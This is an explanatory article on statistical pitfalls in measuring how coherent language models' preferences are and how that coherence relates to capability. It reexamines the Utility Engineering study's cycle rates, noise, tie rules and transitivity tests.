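# Statistical pitfalls in correlating preference coherence with model capability

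## How a trend between coherence and capability is estimated

Preference coherence is how well a chooser's pairwise choices fit a single ranking of the options. Researchers measure it in large language models by asking a model many times which of two outcomes it would prefer and checking whether the answers are consistent. With scores for enough models, they can plot coherence against a measure of general ability, with one point per model, and look for a trend.

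The best-known plot of preference coherence against model capability slopes upward. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took this slope as evidence that language models acquire value systems as they become more capable. They were concerned about risk, which they saw as depending on a system's goals as well as its capability. The slope is the result of many steps, and judging it requires knowing what was done at each one.

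### Preferences, cycles and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent ranks X above Y. An agent who ranks them equally is indifferent. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also prefers X to Z.

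The outcomes in the *Utility Engineering* study include receiving a horse, receiving a kayak and receiving ten dollars. If someone picks the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the money and the horse over the money, their choices fit a ranking. We can number the options (3 for the horse, 2 for the kayak, 1 for the money) so that the higher number always wins. If they instead pick the money over the horse, the three options form a loop, called a cycle. No numbers can represent these choices, because the horse's number would have to exceed the kayak's, the kayak's would have to exceed the money's, and the money's would have to exceed the horse's.

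The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they cost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents each time she swaps a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C, then B, then A again, leaving her with her original stamp and thirty cents poorer, and can then repeat the trades. Philosophers still dispute whether a rational agent's preferences must be transitive, and real people's preferences sometimes aren't.

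A rule that attaches numbers to options in this way is a utility function if $u(X) > u(Y)$ exactly when the agent prefers X to Y. Dean's (2015) lecture notes, *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, include the theorem that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences meet the two conditions above, completeness and transitivity. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 300, 2 and −7 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1. The theorem is useful because it makes the vague question of whether a set of preferences is coherent testable by checking whether any utility function fits the choices.

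### From single answers to win probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues began with 500 outcomes, each a short text about a possible state of the world. Some are trivial and personal, like the kayak, and others are large, such as global poverty falling by 10%, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. They collected preferences over these outcomes from 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models.

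The researchers used forced-choice comparisons. Each prompt describes two outcomes, labelled Option A and Option B, as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The model must reply with only "A" or "B". Because it cannot answer "neither", it can never leave a pair unranked, so the researchers could not directly check completeness as defined above. As a stand-in, they measured how firmly the model favours one side when they repeat the question.

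Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers at the default randomness setting (a "temperature" of 1.0), which the team used. They therefore asked each question repeatedly, ten times with the outcomes in each order, and pooled the 20 answers. They swapped the order because some models lean towards one answer letter. If a model picks the horse nine times out of ten when the horse comes first and seven times out of ten when it comes second, the horse's win probability against its rival is 16/20, or 80%.

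Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and 20 answers for each would come to about 2.5 million answers per language model. The team instead used 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total, which required about 179,000 answers per model. They started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared twice, and fitted provisional utilities. They then added pairs in batches of 500, refitting the utilities after each batch. For each batch, they favoured pairs whose outcomes had few comparisons so far and similar provisional utilities, because comparing closely matched outcomes is more informative than comparing outcomes that are far apart.

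This adaptive choice overrepresents close calls in the fitting data. The evaluation pairs do not have this bias, because the team always drew them at random and kept them out of the fit.

### The Thurstonian utility model

An ordinary utility function predicts that the better option wins every time. Real answers are messier, so the researchers used a random utility model, which gives each option a score plus random noise and predicts choices from the noisy scores. Theirs is the Thurstonian version, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who introduced the approach in the 1920s. The utility of each outcome $x$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, independently of the others. To predict how often $x$ beats $y$, the model divides the gap between their means by the combined spread of their noise and converts the result into a probability:

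$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half.

In an invented example, the horse has a mean of 2, the kayak 1 and the money 0, each with a variance of 0.5, so the square root in the formula equals 1. The formula then predicts that the horse beats the kayak in 84% of comparisons, the kayak beats the money in 84%, and the horse beats the money in 98%. The means and variances that give the first two figures also determine the third. The formula puts the win probability above one half exactly when $\mu_x$ exceeds $\mu_y$, so the winners it predicts always form a ranking. If a language model's majority choices form a cycle, such as horse over kayak, kayak over money and money over horse, the fitted utilities must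 get the winner wrong in at least one of the three pairs.

The utility model has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes. Fitting adjusts them until the predicted win probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

### The scores

The main score is held-out utility accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons that the fitted utilities predict correctly. Mazeika and colleagues reduced each predicted and observed probability to the option it favored before comparing them, so a prediction of 95% counts as correct when the observed probability is 55%, while a prediction of 51% counts as a miss when the observed probability is 49%.

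Two other scores come directly from the win probabilities. Average confidence is the mean probability of the more popular side in each comparison, so a 90–10 split counts as 90% and an even split as 50%. It measures decisiveness and serves as a proxy for completeness. Cycle probability is the chance that three outcomes sampled at random from the comparisons form a loop, and the study reports it as a logarithm.

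Two further scores test how models value gambles. An agent has the expected utility property if it values a gamble at the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If getting 100 dollars has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of −1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0. The researchers had the models compare such gambles with other outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. The expected-utility loss is the mean gap between the gambles' fitted utilities and the weighted averages. The second test used what the study calls implicit lotteries, where the prompts gave no probabilities and the model had to infer them. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be close to the average utility of the individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their inferred chances.

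### One point per model

The team plotted each model's accuracy on a test called MMLU on the horizontal axis, as a proxy for its capability. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the test, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. One question asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 (76). Another asks which damaged vessel explains a patient's low blood calcium after thyroid surgery. Every question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 43.9% in 2020. The axis in the coherence plots runs from about 50% to about 90%.

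A correlation coefficient condenses such a plot into one number between −1 and 1. For points with coordinates $x_i$ and $y_i$ and averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is positive when models with above-average capability tend to have above-average coherence, negative when they tend to have below-average coherence, and 1 or −1 only when all points lie on a sloping straight line. The regression line is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is the average change in the coherence score for each extra point of capability.

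Three hypothetical models have MMLU accuracies of 50, 70 and 90 and held-out utility accuracies of 70, 90 and 95, respectively. The correlation is 0.94 and the slope is 0.625, so coherence, measured by utility accuracy, rises by about six points for every ten points of MMLU. If every model's distance from the average coherence score were halved, the slope would also halve, but the correlation would not change. Neither number identifies the cause of the rise.

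Mazeika and colleagues report their correlations as percentages, so that 75.6% means $r = 0.756$:

| Score | Change expected if coherence rises | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out utility accuracy | Up | 75.6% |
| Average confidence | Up | 87.3% |
| Log of cycle probability | Down | −78.7% |
| Expected-utility loss, stated probabilities | Down | −87.4% |
| Expected-utility loss, implicit lotteries | Down | −67.6% |

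Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between models that a straight line accounts for. That share is 57% for held-out utility accuracy, 76% for expected-utility loss with stated probabilities, and 46% for implicit lotteries. All five results point the same way, but they are not independent. The first three use the same models' comparisons of the same outcomes, and the two gamble scores use utilities from the same kind of fit. A model that answers erratically could do badly on all five.

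### What the researchers conclude

Mazeika and colleagues find that large language models (LLMs) become more decisive with scale, which they treat as a form of emerging completeness, though they concede that decisive answers could still be arranged at random. Preference cycles become rarer with scale and fall below 1% in the largest models, so the arrangements do not look random. A utility function also predicts larger models' choices better, so these choices increasingly resemble those of an agent that has one. They conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* put it more strongly for a general audience, describing models that systematically rank outcomes and optimise for internally learned values.

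A utility model with 1,000 adjustable numbers might find a ranking in any set of answers, even random ones. The version of the paper for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, tests for this with a comparison that is missing from the results section of the February 2025 version. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a respondent that outputs "A" or "B" with equal probability and put its answers through the same procedure. The fitted utilities predicted 50.3% of the random respondent's held-out comparisons, no better than chance, and 92.0% of those for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Average confidence was 58.7% for the random respondent (above one half because 20 random answers seldom split evenly) and 90.3% for GPT-4o. The logs of cycle probability were −0.484 and −1.61, respectively. If those are base-10 logarithms, as in the paper's plot, cycles occurred in about 33% of the random respondent's triples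 and about 2.5% of GPT-4o's.

The baseline is useful because random choices over hundreds of outcomes are extremely unlikely to be even roughly transitive. The researchers therefore argue that a good fit separates data generated by an underlying utility function from random data, "clearly distinguishing coherent value systems from noise".

The coin-flipping baseline seems to answer the worry about overfitting. GPT-4o's 92% is not a by-product of the fitting software. The claim about a trend needs further evidence because it concerns differences among models. Suppose a small model scores 70%. Its ranking may be loose and partly contradictory, or it may be coherent but obscured by noisy answers. The baseline marks the bottom of the scale but doesn't distinguish these two cases, and only the first would mean that values become more coherent with capability.

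The study offers other evidence, but it has a similar gap. The team put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded instructions and with different option labels, and the utilities barely changed. This is good evidence that these two models give stable answers, but it doesn't show whether the weakest models, which anchor the lower end of the trend, would do the same. The researchers also trained simple linear predictors (probes) to read an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and much better for one with 70 billion. But the team trained the probes on the same preference data and judged them by how well they accounted for the same kind of choices. If the small model's choices are noisier, that noise affects both its probe's training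 and its probe's score.

### Where error can enter

Errors can enter at every step between a single answer and the regression line. Random answers can lower a model's scores, and pooling 20 of them can hide the randomness. Noise alone can produce preference cycles. A model may favour the first option regardless of which outcome is listed there, refuse to choose, or reply in a form the software cannot read. Scores with a floor, a ceiling or a cut-off at one half can make a linear relation look curved or create a sudden jump. MMLU may measure something narrower than capability, such as skill at answering with a single letter. Models that share a developer or a parent model provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, may raise both benchmark accuracy and decisiveness, and so produce a correlation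 even if neither affects the other.

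## Random answers and the averaging that removes them

A model can rank every outcome consistently and still produce preference cycles, because its individual answers are partly random. Suppose the model ranks A above B and B above C, and whenever researchers ask it to choose between two of them, it picks the higher-ranked one with probability $p$, independently of its other answers.

If the researchers ask about each pair once, the answers can form a loop in two ways. The model may follow its ranking on A against B and on B against C but depart from it on A against C, which has probability $p \times p \times (1-p)$. Or it may depart from its ranking on both neighbouring pairs and follow it on A against C, which has probability $(1-p) \times (1-p) \times p$. The cycle probability is the sum:

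$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

A model that answers at random ($p = 0.5$) produces cycles 25% of the time. This falls to 21% at $p = 0.7$, 9% at 0.9 and about 1% at 0.99. The ranking is the same in every case, so a model that only becomes more decisive will also look more transitive.

We can rewrite the formula as $p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - (p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2$. The term in brackets is the distance of the win probability from one half, which is how researchers measure decisiveness. In this simple case, cycle probability and decisiveness therefore measure the same thing.

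The same link affects how to read *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 20 models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora, and then answered it. Each model saw 900 pairs, apparently once each, and the researchers counted cycles in the observed choices. Cycle probability fell with capability ($r = -0.67$) and preference strength rose ($r = 0.51$). These may not be separate findings, because if the models differed only in how noisily they expressed equally firm rankings, either result would lead us to expect the other.

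Real win probabilities vary from pair to pair. In the earlier example, the horse, the kayak and the money had utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the predicted win probabilities were 84%, 84% and 98%. The same calculation gives a cycle probability of 4% for these, well below the 13% for three pairs at 84%. A second chooser with the same utilities but noise four times as wide would have win probabilities of 60%, 60% and 69%, and a cycle probability of 22%. A researcher who saw only the cycle rates might wrongly conclude that the second chooser had much less coherent values.

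### What twenty answers remove

Researchers can reduce the noise by asking each question several times and keeping the majority answer. This replaces $p$ with a larger number $q$, the chance that the majority favours the higher-ranked outcome, and the cycle probability becomes $q(1-q)$. At $p = 0.7$, the higher-ranked outcome wins in 95.2% of sets of 20 answers and ties in 3.1%. If a coin toss settles ties, $q$ is 96.7% and the cycle probability is about 3%, down from 21% with single answers.

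The benefit depends heavily on how noisy the model was to begin with:

| Win probability $p$ | Cycles, 1 answer per pair | Cycles, majority of 5 | Cycles, majority of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.55 | 24.8% | 24.1% | 22.1% |
| 0.60 | 24.0% | 21.7% | 15.1% |
| 0.70 | 21.0% | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| 0.80 | 16.0% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 9.0% | 0.8% | below 0.001% |

Every row except the first describes a model with a perfect ranking. Twenty answers per pair almost eliminate cycles at $p = 0.8$ but barely reduce them at $p = 0.55$, where it would take more than 300 answers per pair to bring cycles down to 3%. Using the same 20 answers per pair for every model therefore removes most of the noise from decisive models but leaves indecisive ones nearly as noisy as before.

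Averaging can exaggerate a trend. Between $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.8$, the single-answer cycle rate falls by a third, while the rate after a majority vote over 20 answers falls by about 99%. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the first drop is about 0.2 units and the second about 2. Averaging can also hide a difference. Models with $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.99$ have single-answer cycle rates of 9% and 1%, but both have almost no cycles after a majority vote.

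Held-out utility accuracy has the same weakness. Even if the fitted utilities recover a model's ranking exactly, the majority of 20 answers will sometimes contradict that ranking, so the expected accuracy is only $q$, which is 67% at $p = 0.55$, 81% at 0.6 and 97% at 0.7. The accuracy axis in the plot by Mazeika and colleagues runs from 65% to 100%, so noise alone could spread equally coherent models over most of it. The hypothetical small model that scored 70% could have a complete, consistent ranking and a win probability of 0.56. Real models face a mix of easy and hard pairs, so these figures illustrate how large the effect of noise could be and aren't estimates of its actual size.

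Averaging removes only the randomness that changes from one answer to the next. A model might misjudge a particular pair in the same way every time, perhaps because one phrase in an outcome misleads it. If it misjudges each pair with probability $1-p$ and repeats the same mistake every time, the cycle probability is $p(1-p)$ no matter how many answers we average.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, separate random from systematic errors in a different setting, where language models judge other models' responses. They attribute preference cycles mainly to random error and find them in 5.0% of evaluations by GPT-5.2 and 8.2% of those by DeepSeek-V3.2. These percentages are not comparable with a rate per triple, because each evaluation covers four responses and counts if there is a cycle anywhere among them. A judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would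 produce a cycle in 62.5% of such evaluations, compared with 25% of triples.

Their remedy is to find an overall ranking that fits most of the judgments and discard the judgments that contradict it. This is reasonable for their purpose of producing cleaner rewards for training. It would be useless as a step before measuring coherence, because it guarantees that no cycles remain, and even random answers would come out perfectly transitive.

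### The floor under average confidence

Average confidence, the mean share of the more popular side, exceeds 50% even for a coin-flipper, because 20 answers seldom split evenly. We can calculate the excess exactly. Let $X$ be the number of times the coin-flipper picks the first outcome in $n$ answers, where $n$ is even. The expected share of the more popular side is

$$\frac{E[\max(X,\, n-X)]}{n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\binom{n}{n/2}}{2^n}$$

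The last fraction is the probability of an exact tie. For $n = 20$ it is 17.6%, and adding half of that to 50% gives 58.8%. The simulated coin-flipper of Mazeika and colleagues scored 58.7%, so this part of the baseline behaves as expected.

The floor depends on how many answers the researchers collect. It is 75% with two answers, 62.3% with ten and 54.0% with a hundred. With a single answer, every model scores 100%. Average confidence can therefore be compared across studies only if they used the same number of answers. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating preference strength from fitted win probabilities, though they do so to remove the effect of option order.

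A finite sample also inflates measured confidence more for noisy models than for decisive ones. With 20 answers, measured confidence is too high by an average of 8.8 percentage points when the true win probability is 0.5, about two points when it is 0.6, and only 0.2 points when it is 0.7. If weak models have true win probabilities near 0.5, the measured rise in confidence with capability understates the real one. The same sample size can therefore make a confidence trend too shallow while making a cycle trend too steep.

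### Temperature

Researchers can also reduce the randomness in each answer by lowering the temperature. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so a model that favours the horse over the kayak by 7 to 3 at a temperature of 1 favours it by 49 to 9 at 0.5. Its win probability rises from 70% to 84%, and if the same holds for all three pairs, its single-answer cycle rate falls from 21% to 13%.

At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so a model with a fixed ranking produces no cycles. For a given prompt, one answer at temperature 0 matches the majority vote of an unlimited number of answers at temperature 1. However, a slight leaning then looks the same as a firm preference, because a model that would pick the horse 51% of the time at temperature 1 now picks it every time. If the researchers pool results from both option orders, the horse's share can only be 0%,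 50% or 100%.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature and the number of answers for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The fitted mean utilities from different temperatures correlated above 0.99. For GPT-4o, the number of answers mattered more than the temperature, although going beyond 20 answers changed the utilities very little.

This test, like the team's tests with other languages and wordings, covers only two fairly capable models. It also doesn't test the coherence scores. A correlation between two sets of utilities measures whether the outcomes keep their relative positions, which they can do even if decisiveness and cycle probability change a great deal. A more useful check would recalculate the coherence scores at several temperatures and sample sizes for every model on the plot, especially the weakest, for which the table above suggests that 20 answers may be far too few.

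### Ties

Twenty answers about a pair can split evenly, so a researcher who counts cycles needs a rule for ties. If A beats B and B beats C, a tie between A and C violates transitivity in the textbook sense, but a program that looks only for cycles will miss this violation because it isn't a cycle.

Liu and colleagues, for example, draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and draw nothing for a tie, so a tied pair can never complete a cycle. Other rules are just as easy to defend, and they give quite different results for the same answers:

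| Treatment of a tied pair | Cycle rate, coin-flipper | Cycle rate, fixed ranking with $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| It can't belong to a cycle | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Its triples drop out of the count | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| A coin toss picks the winner | 25.0% | 3.1% |
| It is a violation if the other two choices imply a winner | 31.9% | 4.6% |

All the figures assume 20 answers per pair. The strictest rule more than doubles the coin-flipper's rate compared with the most lenient one, and nearly triples the rate of the model at $p = 0.7$. At $p = 0.9$ the choice of rule makes no practical difference because ties almost never happen. Ties can be much more common than in these calculations, since a model that always picks the first option will tie on every pair once the researchers pool the answers from both orders.

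### The published cycle figures

In the NeurIPS version of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues report a log score of −0.484 for random answers, which is a cycle probability of 32.8% on the plot's base-10 scale. This baseline is higher than expected, because three fair coin flips form a cycle only 25% of the time. Natural logarithms would make it 62%, which is even further from 25%.

Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the sample was small. With 1,000 independent triples, the result should land within three points of 25% about 95% of the time. The tie rule is a more likely explanation, though this is still a guess based on one number. If a tied pair counts as a violation whenever the other two choices imply a winner, random answers should score 31.9%. That is the closest match among the simple rules, and sampling error in a few thousand triples could easily produce the remaining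 gap of 0.9 points.

The published text leaves this question unresolved. Both versions of the paper refer readers to Appendix C for how the team sampled triples, but that appendix contains robustness checks in the February 2025 version and a list of limitations in the NeurIPS version. Neither appendix describes the sampling, and neither version of the paper states the tie rule. The natural place to look for both is the public code repository that the team names.

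GPT-4o's 2.5% is compatible with a rate below 1% for the largest models if other models did better than GPT-4o. The study also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. However, the lowest label on the plot's vertical axis is −2.0, which is exactly 1%, so any model with a rate below 1% must sit at or beyond the bottom of the labelled range.

The choice of tie rule probably doesn't matter much for the trend. In the calculated examples, switching from coin tosses to the strict tie rule adds between 0.1 and 0.2 to the log score of an indecisive model and nothing to that of a very decisive one. The labelled range of the plot is 1.4 units, so the strict rule would make the line somewhat steeper but could not produce the trend on its own. The missing details matter more to anyone comparing a new model with the published baseline, because a different tie rule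 could move the new score by more than the difference of interest.

### Triples made of close calls

The choice of triples could have a larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues write that they sampled triples at random from the preference graph, which consists of the pairs they asked the model to compare. The graph covers only about 7% of all pairs. If those pairs had been chosen at random, about 7,700 of the 20.7 million possible triples would have had all three comparisons. But the fitting procedure favoured pairs with similar provisional utilities, so triples from the graph probably contain more near-ties than triples from the full list of outcomes.

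Most of the cycles occur among outcomes with similar utilities. With the same noise as in the original example, three outcomes with utilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 form a cycle about 20% of the time even after a majority vote over 20 answers, while the horse, kayak and money from that example almost never do.

In real judgments, inconsistency is strongly concentrated in close calls. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) covers a system called JEV, which compared pairs of statements for replications of political science studies. JEV judged 27,367 pairs in both orders. In the fifth of pairs where its choices were least certain, swapping the order reversed the choice 37% of the time, and these pairs account for about 84% of all reversals. No choice changed in the 12,103 pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability above 95%.

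The same study included a complete round robin of 80 responses, which rules out selective sampling because it covers every triple. Of the 82,160 triples, 639 (0.8%) were cycles. A sample weighted towards close calls would presumably have given a higher rate.

In *Utility Engineering*, this bias probably flattened the reported trend rather than producing it. A decisive model has nearly all its cycles among close calls, so a sample rich in close calls can multiply its cycle rate. A coin-flipper is equally unsure about every pair, so the same sampling doesn't raise its rate. The adaptive procedure may even lower that rate slightly. If the coin-flipper happens to choose A over B and B over C, the fitted utilities place A and C far apart, and the procedure then tends to skip the comparison that could complete the cycle. Oversampling close calls therefore can't explain a baseline of 33%.

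Random answers might still explain much of GPT-4o's 2.5% cycle rate. Suppose GPT-4o were indifferent among all three outcomes in one out of ten sampled triples and ranked the rest perfectly. Its majority answers on the indifferent triples would be coin tosses, and the overall cycle rate would be 2.5%. Genuinely circular preferences could give the same rate. Telling the two explanations apart takes a formal test, and Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report more intransitivity in seven open-weight models than noise around a single ranking can explain.

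### Whether noise is a kind of incoherence

There is a good case that unreliable choices are themselves a failure of coherence, and that averaging them away discards part of the effect. The discussion so far has instead treated noise as an obstacle to measuring the model's real preferences.

The money-pump argument supports this view. If cycles are bad because they cost money, noise is bad for the same reason. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, but her choices follow that preference only 70% of the time. A dealer keeps offering her whichever stamp she doesn't have, and she pays ten cents each time she accepts. She sometimes pays to give up A and then pays again to get it back. In the long run she accepts a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of the offers, or 42%, and loses 4.2 cents per offer. At $p = 0.99$ she would lose about 0.2 cents. The fraction she accepts is twice the cycle probability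 for three options, even though she has only two stamps and no circular preferences.

Wang and colleagues take a similar position on cycles that come from a preference for the first or second option. They argue that it shouldn't matter whether the cause is this bias or an inconsistent utility function, because the choices are "incoherent either way". The same argument extends to random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as part of what they measure, since they use average confidence as a proxy for completeness.

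This seems right as a point about behaviour. Someone who uses a model normally gets one answer rather than a majority vote. A model that answers more consistently is more predictable and harder to exploit, so if capable models are less noisy, that is a real finding about them.

The difficulty lies in inferring values from behaviour. If noise explains the whole trend, small models may already have equally complete rankings, which asking more often or lowering the temperature would reveal. It would be odd to say that changing the sampling settings made a value system emerge, so it would be better to say that models express their preferences more reliably as they improve.

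A single-answer score measures how reliable the model's choices are, while a score from a very large number of answers comes close to measuring the ranking behind them. A score from twenty answers reflects both, but it mostly describes the ranking if the model is decisive and still mostly describes noise if the model is indecisive.

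## Testing whether cycles are more than noise

When a model has a fixed ranking, asking each question enough times removes the cycles that come from random answers. If cycles remain, either the sample is still too small or a single ranking doesn't describe the choices. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how to tell these cases apart in people, and researchers now apply the psychologists' tests to language models.

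### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity concerns definite preferences, so a test on win probabilities needs a probabilistic version. Write $P_{AB}$ for the probability that A beats B, and suppose that A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. Three conditions are in common use:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: $P_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: $P_{AC} \ge \min(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$
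- Strong stochastic transitivity: $P_{AC} \ge \max(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, discusses the weak and strong forms of stochastic transitivity for human choices. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of roundworms choosing between odours, sets out the weak, moderate and strong forms.

Suppose a model picks the horse over the kayak 80% of the time, the kayak over the money 70% of the time, and the horse over the money 75% of the time. These choices pass the weak form, because 75% is above one half, and the moderate form, because 75% is above 70%. They fail the strong form, which requires the model to pick the horse over the money at least as often as it picks the horse over the kayak, because 75% is below 80%. The majority choices still form a perfect ranking, with the horse first, the kayak second and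 the money last.

A single ranking guarantees the strong form only if every option has the same kind of noise. The utility model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it can produce this failure. Suppose the horse, the kayak and the money have mean utilities of 0.69, 0.52 and 0, with variances of 0.04, 0 and 1. The model then predicts that the horse beats the kayak 80% of the time, the kayak beats the money 70% of the time, and the horse beats the money 75% of the time. The money's utility is so noisy that it sometimes beats even the horse.

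That utility model does guarantee the moderate form. Let $d_{AB}$ be the combined spread $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$ and $z_{AB}$ the utility gap divided by that spread. The gaps add up, so

$$z_{AC} = \frac{z_{AB}\,d_{AB} + z_{BC}\,d_{BC}}{d_{AC}}$$

$z_{AC}$ cannot be less than the smaller of $z_{AB}$ and $z_{BC}$, because $d_{AB}+d_{BC}$ is at least $d_{AC}$. A language model that violates only the strong form may therefore still have a utility function of the type Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

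### What a cycle count leaves open

A model might also have several rankings and switch between them from question to question. Suppose it ranks the options A, B, C 70% of the time and C, B, A the other 30%. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 70% of the time. A model with the single ranking A, B, C and a 30% error rate has the same win probabilities, so both models produce cycles equally often.

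Neither cycle counts nor any other statistic computed from independent pairwise answers can distinguish these two models. A single utility scale would fit both perfectly. Held-out utility accuracy is even less informative here because it depends only on which option in each pair wins the majority, so a model that reverses its whole ranking in 30% of conversations can still score high.

Some mixtures of transitive rankings do produce a cycle when the choices are pooled. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places three times a week. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center (A) over the library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks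 the nearer place, so her choices follow three transitive rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, even though the totals make her look irrational.

Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. They form a cycle 33% of the time with one answer per pair, and 82% of the time with a majority vote over 20 answers per pair. Collecting more answers therefore removes cycles when the choices come from one noisy ranking, but adds them when rankings conflict in this way.

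Regenwetter and colleagues prefer to test directly whether some mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. For up to five options, this is possible exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality:

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

They contrast the adviser with a colleague who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but no mixture of rankings can produce his percentages. Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. Such rankings can make up at most 20% of the mixture, but he picks C over A 30% of the time.

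The tests can therefore disagree in either direction:

| Win probabilities: A over B, B over C, A over C | Weak form | Strong form | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 70%, 75% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 67%, 67%, 33% (the adviser) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 90%, 90%, 70% (her colleague) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Cycle counts are also a poor measure of how far choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues take a perfect ranking of the numbers 0 to 101 and reverse one pair. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one cycle, but reversing 0 and 101 creates 100. In a related criticism, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argued in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, by Kalenscher and colleagues, that the study's index of intransitivity did not rest on a quantitative model of choice.

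At the other extreme, Tversky repeats a warning from the psychologist H. W. Morrison that counting cycles can't distinguish thoroughly circular preferences from random ones. With $k$ options, the largest possible share of triples that form cycles is about $(k+1)/(4(k-2))$. This is 50% for five options but only 25.2% for 500, the number of outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, which is barely above the 25% expected from coin flips. A low cycle rate is good evidence of an approximate ranking, but a rate near 25% in a weak model could come from either guessing or a systematic, circular rule.

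### Tversky's gambles and sampling error

To show that people can be intransitive in a predictable way, Tversky built five gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He displayed the chances as areas on a spinner, so small differences were hard to see. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were close together and the better chance when they were far apart, which is a reasonable rule but leads to a cycle.

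Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who seemed to follow the rule, and asked each about every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student picked the larger prize in 75% to 85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but picked the gamble with the largest prize over the one with the best chance of winning only 15% of the time. Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight students at the 5% significance level.

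The result depended on how significance was calculated. An observed proportion can fall on the wrong side of one half by chance, and a test has to allow for this across all the triples at once. Tversky compared his statistic with a standard chi-square distribution, which is wrong for hypotheses made of inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues report that a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne used the correct distribution and found only one of the violations significant. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalyzed 107 data sets from groups of people. Twelve fell outside the range that a mixture of rankings allows, but only four did so significantly. About five would do so by chance if a mixture of rankings held for every data set and the true proportions were right at the limit of that range.

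Researchers still dispute whether human preferences are intransitive. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around a probability paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations that combine transitive preferences with random choice.

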